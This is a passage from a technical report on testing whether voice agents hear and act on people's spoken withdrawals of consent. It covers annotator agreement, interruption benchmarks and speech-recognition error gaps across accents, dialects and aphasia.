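Under an ordinary-listener standard, listeners will sometimes disagree about whether a person has withdrawn consent. Even judges read Schweitzer's words differently. Maynard and colleagues found the mood of many survey calls ambiguous, even though they could replay the recordings, but judging mood is a related task, not the same one. No published study seems to have measured how well annotators agree about spoken withdrawals from a conversation with a voice agent.

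Raw agreement can look impressive because most utterances in a call are plainly not withdrawals. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of utterances as withdrawals, choosing them at random. They will still agree about 90.5% of the time, mostly on the utterances that neither marked:

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible improvement over chance. If the two annotators agreed on 95% of utterances, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, which is a rather modest score on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

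Some disagreement between annotators is error. An evaluator can find part of it by giving each annotator the same clip twice, some days apart, and checking whether their two answers match. Other disagreement comes from a gap in the guide. If only half the annotators count "Can you ring back tomorrow?" as a withdrawal from the current call, the guide needs another sentence, and the annotators should label those clips again.

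The disagreement that remains often reflects real ambiguity or differences in how people talk, and the evaluator should keep it. Suppose ten annotators label "I don't know if I wanna continue in this or not", and four call it a withdrawal. A majority vote would label it "not a withdrawal", the same label "How long will this take?" would get if no annotator called that a withdrawal. Keeping the four votes shows that the first remark is a close case. It also lets someone apply a more cautious threshold later without paying for the labelling again.

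Majority voting can also overrule the only annotators who understood the speaker. "I have a small matter today" may be an obvious refusal to three of ten annotators, who grew up hearing people refuse that way, and mean very little to the other seven. The evaluator should therefore store each annotator's label along with the languages and dialects they know. If people from the speaker's community hear a refusal and others don't, the first group's labels are better evidence of what the speaker meant.

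### What annotators need to hear

Annotators need the audio because a transcript can leave out the evidence of a withdrawal. If the system mistranscribes a withdrawal as "actually about eight", an annotator working from the transcript will label it as an answer to the survey question, and the system's mistake will be scored as correct. Even an accurate transcript usually omits tone and timing.

Whether an utterance counts as a withdrawal also depends on the preceding turns. "No" is a withdrawal if the agent has just asked, "Are you happy to carry on?" but an ordinary answer to "Do you have any other questions?" A third "I'm a bit busy" is stronger evidence of withdrawal than the first, especially if the agent ignored the first two.

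Context after the remark is harder to handle. Conversation analysts use the next turn to work out what a speaker meant, but the agent had to respond without knowing it. Someone who has heard Davis later say he did not want a lawyer will probably hear his "maybe" as weaker than it sounded in the room. Annotators could label the remark using only the call up to that point, then listen to the rest and add a second label for what the person turned out to want. The first label is the fair one for judging the agent's response, and comparing the two shows how often a reasonable listener would have been wrong.

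Requests to stop recording are hard to collect as test data. If the system complies with "I don't want this recorded", the evaluator may have no audio to label. If the audio survives, using it may violate the request. A collection of real calls will therefore tend to contain too few of these withdrawals, and those it does contain may mostly be cases where the system failed. Evaluators can add recordings of volunteers who act out the request and agree in advance to let the audio be kept, but these volunteers may object more plainly than people who really mind being recorded.

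## Whether the system hears a person who speaks while it is talking

Suppose the man in the survey call had said "I'm actually about to eat" while the agent was still reading its question. Blunt refusals often overlap with the other person's speech. The agent would have to pick out the man's voice while its own was playing, and quickly decide whether to stop.

Researchers have often tested interruptions since 2025, but mostly with questions, corrections and changes of topic. Their results show how often an agent might stop talking when a person withdraws consent, but not whether it would understand the withdrawal.

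### From a sound to a decision

A typical system handles an interruption in four steps. The first is echo removal. The microphone may pick up the agent's voice along with the person's, but the software has the audio it is playing, so it can estimate the echo and subtract it. The agent may interrupt itself if too much echo remains, but subtracting too much also removes some of the person's speech, which is worst for people who speak quietly.

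The system next runs voice activity detection, which labels each fraction of a second as speech or not speech. It doesn't identify words, so a television can trigger it. Many systems then require the detected speech to last a minimum time, so that a cough doesn't stop the agent.

Finally, the system classifies the sound. An interruption should stop the agent, but a backchannel, a voice in the background or a remark to someone else in the room should not. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* describes how teams classified these sounds in HumDial, a 2026 challenge for conversational systems. Some used hand-written rules, such as checking for particular words and then comparing meanings. Others trained a small classifier or had a large language model output a label such as "switch" or "continue".

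Some systems use a single audio model that replaces the last three steps with a repeated choice between talking and stopping. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lychee-FD, an open model, makes this choice every 0.4 seconds, while MiniCPM-o 4.5 works in one-second chunks. A person who speaks just after a choice has to wait for the next one.

### How a filter for "yeah" can discard a "no"

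A "no" can be as short as a "yeah", so a rule that ignores speech below a minimum duration can discard some of the plainest refusals. If the minimum is half a second and a caller's "no" lasts a third of a second, the system discards it before interpreting it. "Please take me off your list" would easily be long enough to get through.

A developer could instead transcribe the sound and ignore only words on a list, such as "yeah", "okay" and "mm-hm". This keeps "no" if the transcript is right, but the words on the list don't always mean "carry on". "Okay, okay" can mean "that's enough". "Uh-uh" and "uh-huh" sound similar but have opposite meanings. "No" can also be a backchannel, as when the agent says, "That can't have been easy", and the caller says "no" to agree.

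A backchannel can also turn into an interruption, as in "Yeah, yeah, but I've got to go." *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SID-Bench, a test with 2,200 interruptions, 1,200 of which start as backchannels.

Their own detector repeatedly checks all the audio since the person began speaking and stops the agent after three "interrupt" decisions in a row. A short "no" remains in the audio during later checks, so it can still stop the agent after the person has finished saying it, whereas a simple minimum-duration rule would ignore any "no" shorter than the minimum.

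### Quick to stop, or slow to be distracted

Systems that stop readily for interruptions also tend to stop for other speech. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, measured this with 200 synthetic interruptions, 99 backchannels, 100 remarks addressed to someone else and 100 clips of background speech. They played each one while the system was talking, then used a language model to classify the system's response from a transcript.

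GPT-4o Realtime responded to 78% of the interruptions and stopped in 0.23 seconds on average, but it also responded to 91% of the remarks meant for other people and 93% of the background speech. Amazon's Nova Sonic, by contrast, kept talking after 98% of backchannels (short acknowledgements such as "mm-hm") but responded to only 24% of interruptions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current products, but newer systems face the same trade-off between responding to interruptions and ignoring other speech.

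SID-Bench uses recorded human conversations in Chinese and English to test whether a system hears a person who speaks while it is talking. A basic voice activity detector, which treated any speech as an interruption, had a false-stop rate of 84%. The open model Moshi had a false-stop rate of 1% on the English conversations, but took 2.5 seconds to stop. Xia and colleagues' detector had an overall false-stop rate of 12% and an average delay of 0.39 seconds.

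The delays are not quite comparable, because the researchers recorded when the basic detector detected speech, but for Moshi they recorded when its voice fell silent. Moshi also had many more false alarms when nobody was speaking. It stopped during 168 of 300 nearly silent clips, some of which contained breathing or microphone hiss.

### DuplexAct: stopping every time, eventually

DuplexAct (Dong et al., October 2026) contains 4,691 test instances, of which 2,531 come from recordings of real conversations. It evaluates 14 models, but only ten could take the Stop test, which requires a live exchange. In that test, a separate language model chooses when to play a recorded interruption while the model being tested is talking. The recordings come from conversations in which one person cut in on another with something substantive, such as "And for the speech recognition part, we need a microphone."

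A model passes if it ends the turn it was speaking when the interruption began. There is no deadline, so it fails only if it keeps talking until the end of the recorded interaction. A second score measures whether a model, once it has stopped, stays quiet while the person continues. All four closed models scored at least 96.7% on this too.

The Hold Floor test measures the opposite skill, which is whether the model keeps talking through a backchannel, a background voice or a remark to someone else, without going silent for more than half a second. The table shows the closed models and the fastest and slowest open models.

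| Model | Stopped when interrupted | Average delay | Kept talking when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 1.61 s | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 1.74 s | 70.0% |
| Grok Voice | 100% | 2.37 s | 67.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 100% | 2.41 s | 72.5% |
| Moshi (open) | 98.0% | 0.96 s | 46.8% |
| Raon-SpeechChat (open) | 95.1% | 5.20 s | 91.9% |

An agent could get a perfect score and still talk over an entire short remark. At 150 words a minute, an agent says another four to six words in the time the closed models took to stop. "I'm actually about to eat" takes about a second and a half to say, which is less than that stopping time.

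A model could also score 100% on the Stop test without understanding anything, by stopping at every sound. Suppose that during a day of calls, 10 real interruptions and 100 other sounds overlap with the agent's speech. At GPT-Realtime-2.1's rates, the agent would fall silent about 53 times, but only 10 of those silences would follow an interruption, and perhaps few of those 10 interruptions would be requests to end the call. The number of silences would therefore be poor evidence that the agent respects withdrawals.

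Background voices and remarks to other people must have stopped the models needlessly more often than backchannels did. On average, the models kept talking through 85% to 91% of backchannels, depending on the type, compared with 73% across the Hold Floor test as a whole. A needless pause is a minor nuisance for someone trying to end a call. The danger is that developers will try to prevent these pauses by making the agent harder to interrupt.

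### What a stopping delay measures

A test with a deadline can give very different results. *DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from DuplexAct despite the similar name, required the agent to stop within a set interval and then give a suitable reply in time. GPT Realtime 2.1 passed 47.6% of valid trials and Grok Voice passed 9.8%, although both scored 100% on DuplexAct's Stop test. The deadline may not explain the whole difference, because the tests used different audio and *DuplexAct-Bench* also scored the reply. An agent could stop in time and still fail, so GPT Realtime 2.1 did not necessarily talk over people in more than half the trials.

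Two tests can also report different delays for the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues measure the delay from the first sound the person makes, while Xia and colleagues measure it from the first word that shows an intention to interrupt. Suppose someone says, "Yeah, yeah, but I've got to go", the two "yeahs" take 0.8 seconds, and the agent stops 2 seconds after the first one begins. The delay is 2 seconds by the first method and 1.2 seconds by the second.

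The average delay can also leave out failures. If an agent stops after one second in nine trials and talks for another 20 seconds in the tenth, the average is one second when only successful stops are counted and 2.9 seconds when the failure is counted as 20. Xia and colleagues average only successful stops, whereas Xing and colleagues count each failure as the full evaluation interval. The share of interruptions after which the agent stops within a fixed time is easier to interpret, provided the evaluator also reports how often the agent stops needlessly.

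Xia and colleagues also combine errors and delays into an average penalty in seconds. The penalty for a missed interruption is the length of the unwanted speech that follows. A false stop is penalized by the planned length of the whole turn, because they regard it as a catastrophic failure. This weighting may suit a system that answers general questions, but it has the wrong priorities for withdrawals, because failing to get out of a call is worse than losing a few seconds.

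Some delay comes from waiting for the person to finish. *HiThink Turn* (2026) compared two ways of using the same model's predictions on the interruptions from Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5. In one, the system acted only once it judged that the person's remark was ready for a response. In the other, it could also act as soon as the opening words showed an intention to interrupt. Allowing the system to act early raised the success rate from 89% to 98% and cut the average delay in successful cases from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds. An agent could likewise stop talking when it hears a possible withdrawal, such as "Sorry, I've got...", and work out what the person means while it listens to the rest.

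### "I'm busy, talk later"

HumDial comes closest to testing withdrawals directly. *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test set has 600 interruptions expressing negation or dissatisfaction and another 600 for "silence / termination". Professional actors recorded them, half in Chinese and half in English, from scripts written by a language model.

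The organisers define "silence / termination" as an explicit request to stop speaking, after which the agent should be ready to resume. One Chinese example fits this definition, as it asks the agent to stop talking for now because of a noise outside. But one English example is "I'm busy, talk later", which most people would take as a request to end the call. The category therefore includes both requests to pause and requests to end the call.

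HumDial's official scoring is poorly suited to requests like "stop talking". In all five interruption types, an agent succeeds only if it responds to what the person said. The scoring follows Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, which labels silence after an interruption "unknown". If HumDial applies that definition unchanged, an agent that obeys such a request by going silent gets no credit.

The organisers published only combined interruption scores, which reached 89.7 out of 100 for the best team and 79.8 for Gemini 2.5. Hu and colleagues give separate results for six open models, but these are not comparable with the official scores. They played the actors' recordings while each model was speaking and counted a success if the model stopped within two seconds. The last column shows how often each model wrongly stopped for a backchannel.

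| Model | Language tested | Stopped for negation | Stopped for "silence / termination" | Stopped for a backchannel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | English | 94.3% | 87.2% | 54.0% |
| Lychee-FD | Chinese | 79.5% | 82.4% | 50.5% |
| BayLing-Duplex | English | 65.0% | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| Moshika | English | 41.6% | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| Freeze-Omni | Chinese | 17.3% | 34.3% | 37.6% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Chinese | 14.9% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

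BayLing-Duplex stopped slightly more often for backchannels than for requests to be quiet, so you can infer almost nothing from its stops about what the person wanted. MiniCPM-o 4.5 stopped for about 15% of both kinds of request, yet it passed 98.2% of DuplexAct's Stop trials, where its average delay was 3.47 seconds. The two tests used different recordings, but a two-second limit would have changed its DuplexAct result as well.

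Hu and colleagues then trained some of the models to stop for interruptions and ignore backchannels. This gives the best evidence that a filter for "yeah" can also remove refusals. With a standard reinforcement learning method, which rewards a model for good outcomes, Lychee-FD's rate of stopping for backchannels fell from 50.5% to 0.3%. But it also stopped for fewer real interruptions, and the loss was uneven:

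| What the person did | Stopped before training | Stopped after training |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a follow-up question | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Expressed negation | 79.5% | 45.3% |
| Asked for silence or to end the conversation | 82.4% | 36.3% |

The model learned to ignore "mm-hm", but it also learned to ignore most requests to be quiet. Its success rate across all types of interruption fell from 85.3% to 61.3%, and the drop was larger for requests to stop.

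The researchers' own training method did better. After this training, Lychee-FD stopped for 91.9% of "silence / termination" requests and 89.1% of negations, and its false stops fell to 12.8%. Better training can therefore reduce both missed interruptions and false stops. The method was less successful with MiniCPM-o 4.5, which stopped for 95.5% of follow-up questions after training but only 54.8% of "silence / termination" requests. A company that reports one figure for all interruptions could easily miss a gap that large.

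### Later in the call

Most of these tests involve a single interruption, but a person may put up with several questions before trying to leave. In *MTR-DuplexBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) interrupted models in ten successive rounds of conversation. Moshi succeeded in 72.5% of first rounds but averaged 54.2% over all ten, and the figures for Freeze-Omni were 76.0% and 56.6%. In rounds six to ten alone, the rates work out at roughly 50% for Moshi and 47% for Freeze-Omni.

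Both are older open models, and the test used synthetic English speech, so current commercial agents may hold up better. Still, an evaluator who tests only the start of a call could overestimate how many withdrawals the agent hears near the end.

When an agent fails to stop, what it says next can also become incoherent. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of feeding a person's speech into a model that is already talking. The first mixes the speech directly into the model's input. This design answered questions better, but was more likely to continue incoherently when it failed to stop in time. The second keeps the speech in a separate memory and largely avoided this problem. A caller who says "I've got to go" to the first kind of agent may hear it carry on incoherently and have to repeat themselves.

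### Whose voices the tests use

The tests differ in how closely their audio resembles a real call.

| Test | Interrupting voices | Noise | Accent or telephone audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Synthetic only | Simulated distant voices | Not varied |
| Zhang and colleagues | Synthetic only | Background speech, tested separately | No separate results |
| Xing and colleagues | Mostly synthetic | White noise in all user audio | No separate results |
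| Dong and colleagues | Real recordings for Stop | Simulated distant voices for Hold Floor | Accented synthetic voices, but not for Stop |
| Xia and colleagues | Real recordings | Rain, typing and near-silence, tested separately | Some telephone speech, without separate results |
| Zhao and colleagues | Actors | Other people talking, tested separately | No separate results |

Synthetic voices make a test easy to repeat, but they may be clearer and steadier than the voice of a person trying to interrupt. Actors overlap more naturally, although their irritation is performed. SID-Bench has the most realistic mix of recordings for phone calls, because part of its English material comes from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. A telephone line removes some of the detail in a voice, so results from clear microphone recordings may overstate how well a system hears callers.

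DuplexAct offers a little evidence about dialect. Its real interview recordings come from a corpus of African American speech, and Dong and colleagues report that Stop scores remained high in every setting, including interviews. This suggests that the models eventually stopped for these speakers, but it doesn't show whether they took longer to do so or whether the speakers' words were then transcribed correctly.

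No published test seems to measure how often a voice agent detects a request to end a phone call when people with a range of accents say it over the agent's speech.

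## Speech recognition errors across accents, dialects and disabilities

An agent that stops talking in time must still recognize the person's words correctly. If its speech recognition makes more mistakes with some people's speech, it may also miss more of their withdrawals of consent.

Researchers have measured these differences many times, but they used ordinary conversation and sentences read aloud, not refusals. Their results show whose speech the software transcribes badly, which is only a rough guide to whose refusals it misses.

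### Word error rate

The usual measure is word error rate (WER). Researchers compare the software's transcript with a careful human one and count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). They then divide the total by N, the number of words the person actually said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a woman says, "Please take me off your list", and the software writes "Please take me of the list", two of her six words are wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 33%. Inserted words also count as errors, so WER can exceed 100% if the software adds many words she never said.

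In the best-known study of unequal error rates, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. Companies have since replaced most of that technology, so these figures are out of date.

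Scott and colleagues ran a smaller test on four commercial systems in 2022. Sixteen people from Washington State, four from each of four ethnic groups, read the same list of words in the frame "write ___ today". Average WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers (a Native American people) and 23% for Mexican American speakers. Everyone read the same words, so vocabulary can't explain the differences. But one unusual voice can shift the average of a group of four. Results also varied by system. Amazon's WER was 7% for white speakers and 9% for African American speakers, while IBM's was 21% for both.

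The study also links errors to particular pronunciations. For example, a system may write "pin" for "pen", or "tess" for "test" when the speaker drops the final consonant. Dropping the "t" also makes "can't" sound more like "can", so this could affect refusals in particular, although Scott and colleagues did not test that.

### Is the gap shrinking?

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer speech recognition systems still make more errors on some accents. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, mostly of people reading aloud. For each dataset, they compared mainstream American or standard southern British English with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English.

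The gap shrank significantly over the period on only two of the eight datasets. On one of those two, it widened again with the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period. Improvement has therefore been unreliable, but the gap may also be shrinking on some of the other datasets, because sixteen systems are too few to detect a slow trend.

Newer systems can also be much worse for particular speakers. On one set of short sentences, WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points between an OpenAI system and the next release in the study, a Meta system designed to cover many more languages. It rose far less for American speakers. A company that switched speech recognition suppliers and tested the new system only on American voices could easily miss such a failure. Developers often don't check for these failures either. Only 12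 of the 61 evaluations that Metzger and colleagues counted in the systems' technical reports took any account of accent diversity.

Call-centre conversations are closer to the speech a voice agent receives. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), Beck, Beranek and colleagues recorded 156 people with 14 English accents acting out unscripted calls between customers and agents. They then ran 12 freely downloadable models on the recordings. The table gives the results for nine of the accents.

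| Accent | Average WER, 12 models | WER of the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Southern American | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| African American | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Chinese | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

Even the most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, made more than twice as many errors for Scottish and Singaporean speakers as for general American ones. Some of the difference may come from what people said rather than how they pronounced it, because the conversations were unscripted and each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers.

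The accuracy gap between two groups of speakers can widen in relative terms while narrowing in absolute terms. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English and concluded that the relative gap between native and non-native speakers widens as models improve. On one of their datasets, a small version of OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 3.6% for native speakers and 11.9% for non-native speakers. A larger version had rates of 1.0% and 4.6%. The ratio grew from about 3.3 to 4.6, but the difference fell from 8.3 points to 3.6. Non-native speakers are better off with the larger version, even though its relative gap is wider.

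### Do language models make it worse?

Many recent speech recognisers use a large language model to turn processed sound into text. These models learned mostly from standard written English, so they might "correct" other dialects into something the speaker didn't say. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems on about 43,000 recordings. One system had no language model, three were versions of Whisper, which learns its own language model from transcripts, and five used a separately trained large language model. In the larger of the two datasets, Fair-Speech, Americans from different ethnic groups read the same sentences.

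Black speakers had the highest WER in all nine systems, but the systems with large language models were not consistently more unequal than the others. The WER of the worst-served ethnic group was 2.3 times that of the best-served group for Granite-8B, which uses a large language model, and 3.1 to 4.0 times for the three versions of Whisper. The nine systems also differ in their training data and in how they process sound, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model. Still, it is evidence against the simple prediction that adding one widens racial gaps.

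Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest WER for Black speakers, at 8.5%, but one of the larger relative gaps, because its WER for white speakers was only 2.8%. A company choosing a recogniser needs to see the WER for each group as well as the relative gap, since a system with a high WER for every group can still have a small gap.

### Aphasia and other speech disabilities

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. People with aphasia may pause for a long time, repeat words or use the wrong ones. They may also depend on voice systems more than most people, because aphasia often makes typing difficult.

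*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without. The word error rate was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia on every service. The gap remained when the researchers compared recordings matched on factors such as age, education and background noise. The transcripts date from October 2023, so current services may do better.

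Error rates vary widely among people with aphasia, which the average doesn't show. Mean WER was about 7% for people without aphasia, 12% for those with anomic aphasia, a mild form, and 31% for those with global aphasia, the most severe. A company that tested only people with mild aphasia would underestimate the error rate for those who have the most trouble speaking.

In the audit, Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing during long pauses, so the researchers switched to one that kept going. A voice agent that used the default could have lost everything a person said after the first long pause, including a refusal. Most of the services also removed fillers such as "um" from their transcripts. The six people with aphasia who answered a question about this preferred the most heavily tidied version, which makes sense for dictation, but people often begin a refusal with "um". Mei and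 colleagues removed fillers before calculating their main results, as auditors often do, so their WER figures don't count the missing fillers.

Even human listeners cannot reliably understand some speakers. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a Czech speaker with a severe motor speech impairment. Eight strangers transcribed 25 of the speaker's utterances with an average character error rate (WER calculated with letters instead of words) of 118%. Four of the speaker's own assistants averaged 71%. The best assistant had an error rate of 42%, lower than that of a recogniser adapted to this speaker's voice, but knew in advance roughly what the speaker was likely to say. A person with speech this impaired needs a way to end a call that doesn't depend on speech.

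### Evidence that the gap is small

Some recent results are much more encouraging. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (2026), by Huisman, Popa and colleagues, compared current systems with native Dutch listeners on speech from Dutch children, older Dutch adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium. The systems performed about as well as the listeners and sometimes better, with only slight differences related to age, regional accent and utterance length. It is harder to blame the software for mishearing a refusal that a human caller would also have misheard.

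The researchers call these results preliminary and found that the choice of test recordings affected the comparison. A system that matches human listeners can still treat groups unequally, because people find some accents harder too. A human caller who mishears can also usually tell that something is wrong and ask, which a transcription test doesn't measure.

In a larger Dutch study, *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine company systems and three of their own. For most of the systems, being a non-native speaker or having a severe speech impairment affected accuracy more than region, age or gender did. They infer that ordinary training data already covers regional and age differences well. However, their evidence on speech impairment comes from one man. They also found that companies' updates did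 not always reduce the gaps between groups.

Speech recognition systems do not always do poorly on non-native English accents. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems and found word error rates of 2.2% to 6.8% on these accents, compared with 18% to 29% for English-speaking children. Roll and Graham found almost no difference between native and non-native speakers on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud.

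The type of speech seems to explain part of the disagreement. Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 4.1% on Tay and colleagues' accented clips, which averaged about three and a half seconds. On the call-centre conversations, its WER ranged from 8% for Australian speakers to 20% for Chinese speakers. Some of that increase came from the software that split the long calls into pieces. When people split them instead, Whisper's average WER across all accents fell from 15% to 11%, still well above 4.1%. I would give the call-centre results more weight because someone trying to end a call speaks spontaneously.

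### Why word error rate is not a miss rate

Suppose a man says, "I don't want to do this." If the software drops either "to" or "don't", the word error rate (WER) is 17%, because one of six words is missing. But only dropping "don't" reverses his meaning, because the transcript then reads "I want to do this".

The second error is also harder to repair. A language model can easily recover the meaning of "I don't want do this", but "I want to do this" is grammatical, so nothing in the sentence indicates an error.

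Some scoring software expands "don't" to "do not" before counting, so "I don't want to do this" becomes seven words. If the recognizer drops "do not", the word error rate (WER) is 29%. If it drops only "not" and outputs "I do want to do this", the WER is 14%, the same as if it had dropped only "to".

WER is also an average over everything a person says, and withdrawals are a tiny part of that. If the person speaks 1,000 words in each of 100 calls, including one six-word withdrawal per call, the withdrawals make up 600 of the 100,000 words. A system that missed all 600 and got every other word right would have a WER of only 0.6%. A system with a WER of 10% could still catch every withdrawal if all its mistakes were in words like "the" and "um".

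In real telephone calls, speech with a lower WER can lose its meaning more often. *mu-bench* (Li and Ray, 2026) used 4,270 utterances from calls in five languages to an AI banking agent, and a language model judged whether each transcript kept the caller's meaning. When callers gave details such as names and confirmation codes, WER was lower than for the rest of their speech (15.0% against 18.7%), but the share of utterances with a serious error was higher (28.6% against 17.0%), partly because *mu-bench* counted any misspelling in a name or code as serious. In a refusal, one small word can likewise matter more than all the others.

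Other things being equal, a system probably misses more withdrawals from a group with a higher WER. But nobody can tell how many more from a 5-point gap in WER without testing the system on withdrawals themselves.

### Very short refusals

A person who says only "stop" or "no" gives the software very little audio to recognize. Tay and colleagues tested their seven systems on 318 English clips of fewer than six words, averaging 1.2 seconds. Word error rates ranged from 38.7% for GPT-4o Transcribe to 73.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Human annotators averaged an error rate of 4.7% on samples from the whole benchmark, so most of its recordings were intelligible.

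These WERs somewhat overstate the danger, because one mistake in a one-word clip gives a WER of 100%, and clips like these include sounds such as "hmm", which usually don't matter. Tay and colleagues also scored the systems for invented or seriously distorted meaning. On the short English clips, those scores ranged from 20.5% to 38.5%, which is lower than the WERs but still alarming for an agent that has to recognise "stop".

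Li and Ray's telephone results look far better. The systems they tested lost the meaning of only 2.8% to 5.8% of American English utterances. Those utterances averaged four seconds, and the researchers excluded any that their annotators found unintelligible. The judge also missed about a quarter of the errors that human raters considered serious, so the true rates may be a little higher. Neither study gives separate results for very short utterances by accent. An agent may well transcribe "Please don't call me again" reliably but fail on "Stop", with a larger difference for some accents than others.

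### Lost words, added words and the telephone

Speech recognition software can add a negation as well as drop one. Tay and colleagues give an example in which "no I can" became "no I can't". An error like that could cause a system to wrongly detect a withdrawal of consent. None of these studies reports how often systems add or drop a "not", or whether these errors are more common with some accents.

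A poor connection can remove pieces of speech. Ginjala and colleagues simulated this by silencing several chunks totalling 30% of each recording. On the prompted sentences, WER rose from 4.7% to 33.9% for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B and from 7.8% to 36.8% for Whisper Large v3. Relative gaps between ethnic groups narrowed, but only because error rates rose for every group. If the missing chunk contains "don't", a good recogniser may produce a fluent sentence without it.

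Speech can also get cut off at the end, for instance when a speech detector stops the recording too early. Tay and colleagues found that systems sometimes complete the sentence with words nobody said. If "Don't call me" became "Don't call me today", the recorded withdrawal would cover one day instead of all future calls.

Speech recognition systems invent more text for some speakers than for others. Whisper Large v3 inserted nearly one extra word for every ten spoken by Indian-accented speakers, compared with about one per hundred for American speakers. Insertions made up half of its errors for the Indian-accented speakers. One person said, "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the transcript ended "go and see what happens". The five systems with large language models added far fewer words than Whisper for the Indian-accented speakers, so newer designs have reduced this problem.

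Mei and colleagues found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 involved people with aphasia, who supplied about 70% of the recordings. Longer pauses made invented text more likely. Ginjala and colleagues found that adding silence to recordings roughly quadrupled a small Whisper model's word error rate for African-accented speakers but barely changed it for Canadians. Silence had little effect on the Qwen3 and Canary systems. Hesitant refusals often contain long pauses, so an agent that uses a model like the small Whisper one could do worst when a reluctant speaker has an accent for which pauses increase the model's errors.

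The telephone itself may be a smaller problem. Tay and colleagues passed recordings through the compression that landlines use, and average WER on conversational English rose only from 19.9% to 20.5%. An older mobile standard raised it to 22.9%. Landline compression had a larger effect on sentences read aloud, raising WER from 4.1% to 10.4%.

Accuracy can also depend on whether the speech recognition service receives a complete recording or a live stream. A live agent usually needs streaming, which transcribes speech while the person is still talking. Google's system lost the meaning of 3.2% of Li and Ray's American utterances with complete recordings, but 5.8% with streaming. OpenAI's system did slightly better with streaming. Evaluators should therefore test the mode the agent uses.

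### Testing refusal phrases directly

A better measure is recall on refusal phrases, calculated separately for each group of speakers. Testers would record people saying a fixed set of refusals, transcribe the recordings with the agent's own software, and count how many refusals survive:

recall for a group = refusals that survive transcription / all refusals the group recorded

A transcript preserves a refusal if a reader who also sees the agent's previous question can still tell what the person wants to stop. The reader shouldn't know which group the speaker belongs to. "I don't want do this" would count as a success and "I want to do this" as a failure.

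Suppose 100 people in each of two groups say, "I don't want to do this", and the software makes 12 one-word errors for each group. Each group has said 600 words, so both have a WER of 2%, and an audit based on WER would find them equal. But if every error is a missing "to" in the first group and a missing "don't" in the second, recall is 100% for the first group and 88% for the second.

All speakers in the test should say the same phrases, so that differences between groups come from recognition rather than wording. The phrases should range from "Stop" to "I'm actually about to eat". Results should be reported separately for each phrase, because an average could hide a failure on the shortest ones. The test also needs similar phrases with the opposite meaning, such as "I do want to do this" and "Don't stop", to catch software that adds negations the speaker didn't say.

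Matched wording leaves out the different ways people refuse in different cultures, and it requires people to act out refusals. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) warns that scripted sentences probably understate the errors its speakers would face in everyday conversation. Testers could partly compensate by asking people to refuse in their own words during a role-played call and reporting those results separately.

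Testing with synthetic voices can save money, but it can also understate recognition errors. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper Large v3 had a word error rate of 3.7% on computer-generated child speech and 21.7% on recordings of real children. A test with synthetic accents might be just as misleading. Tests with real recordings need enough speakers in each group for a meaningful comparison.

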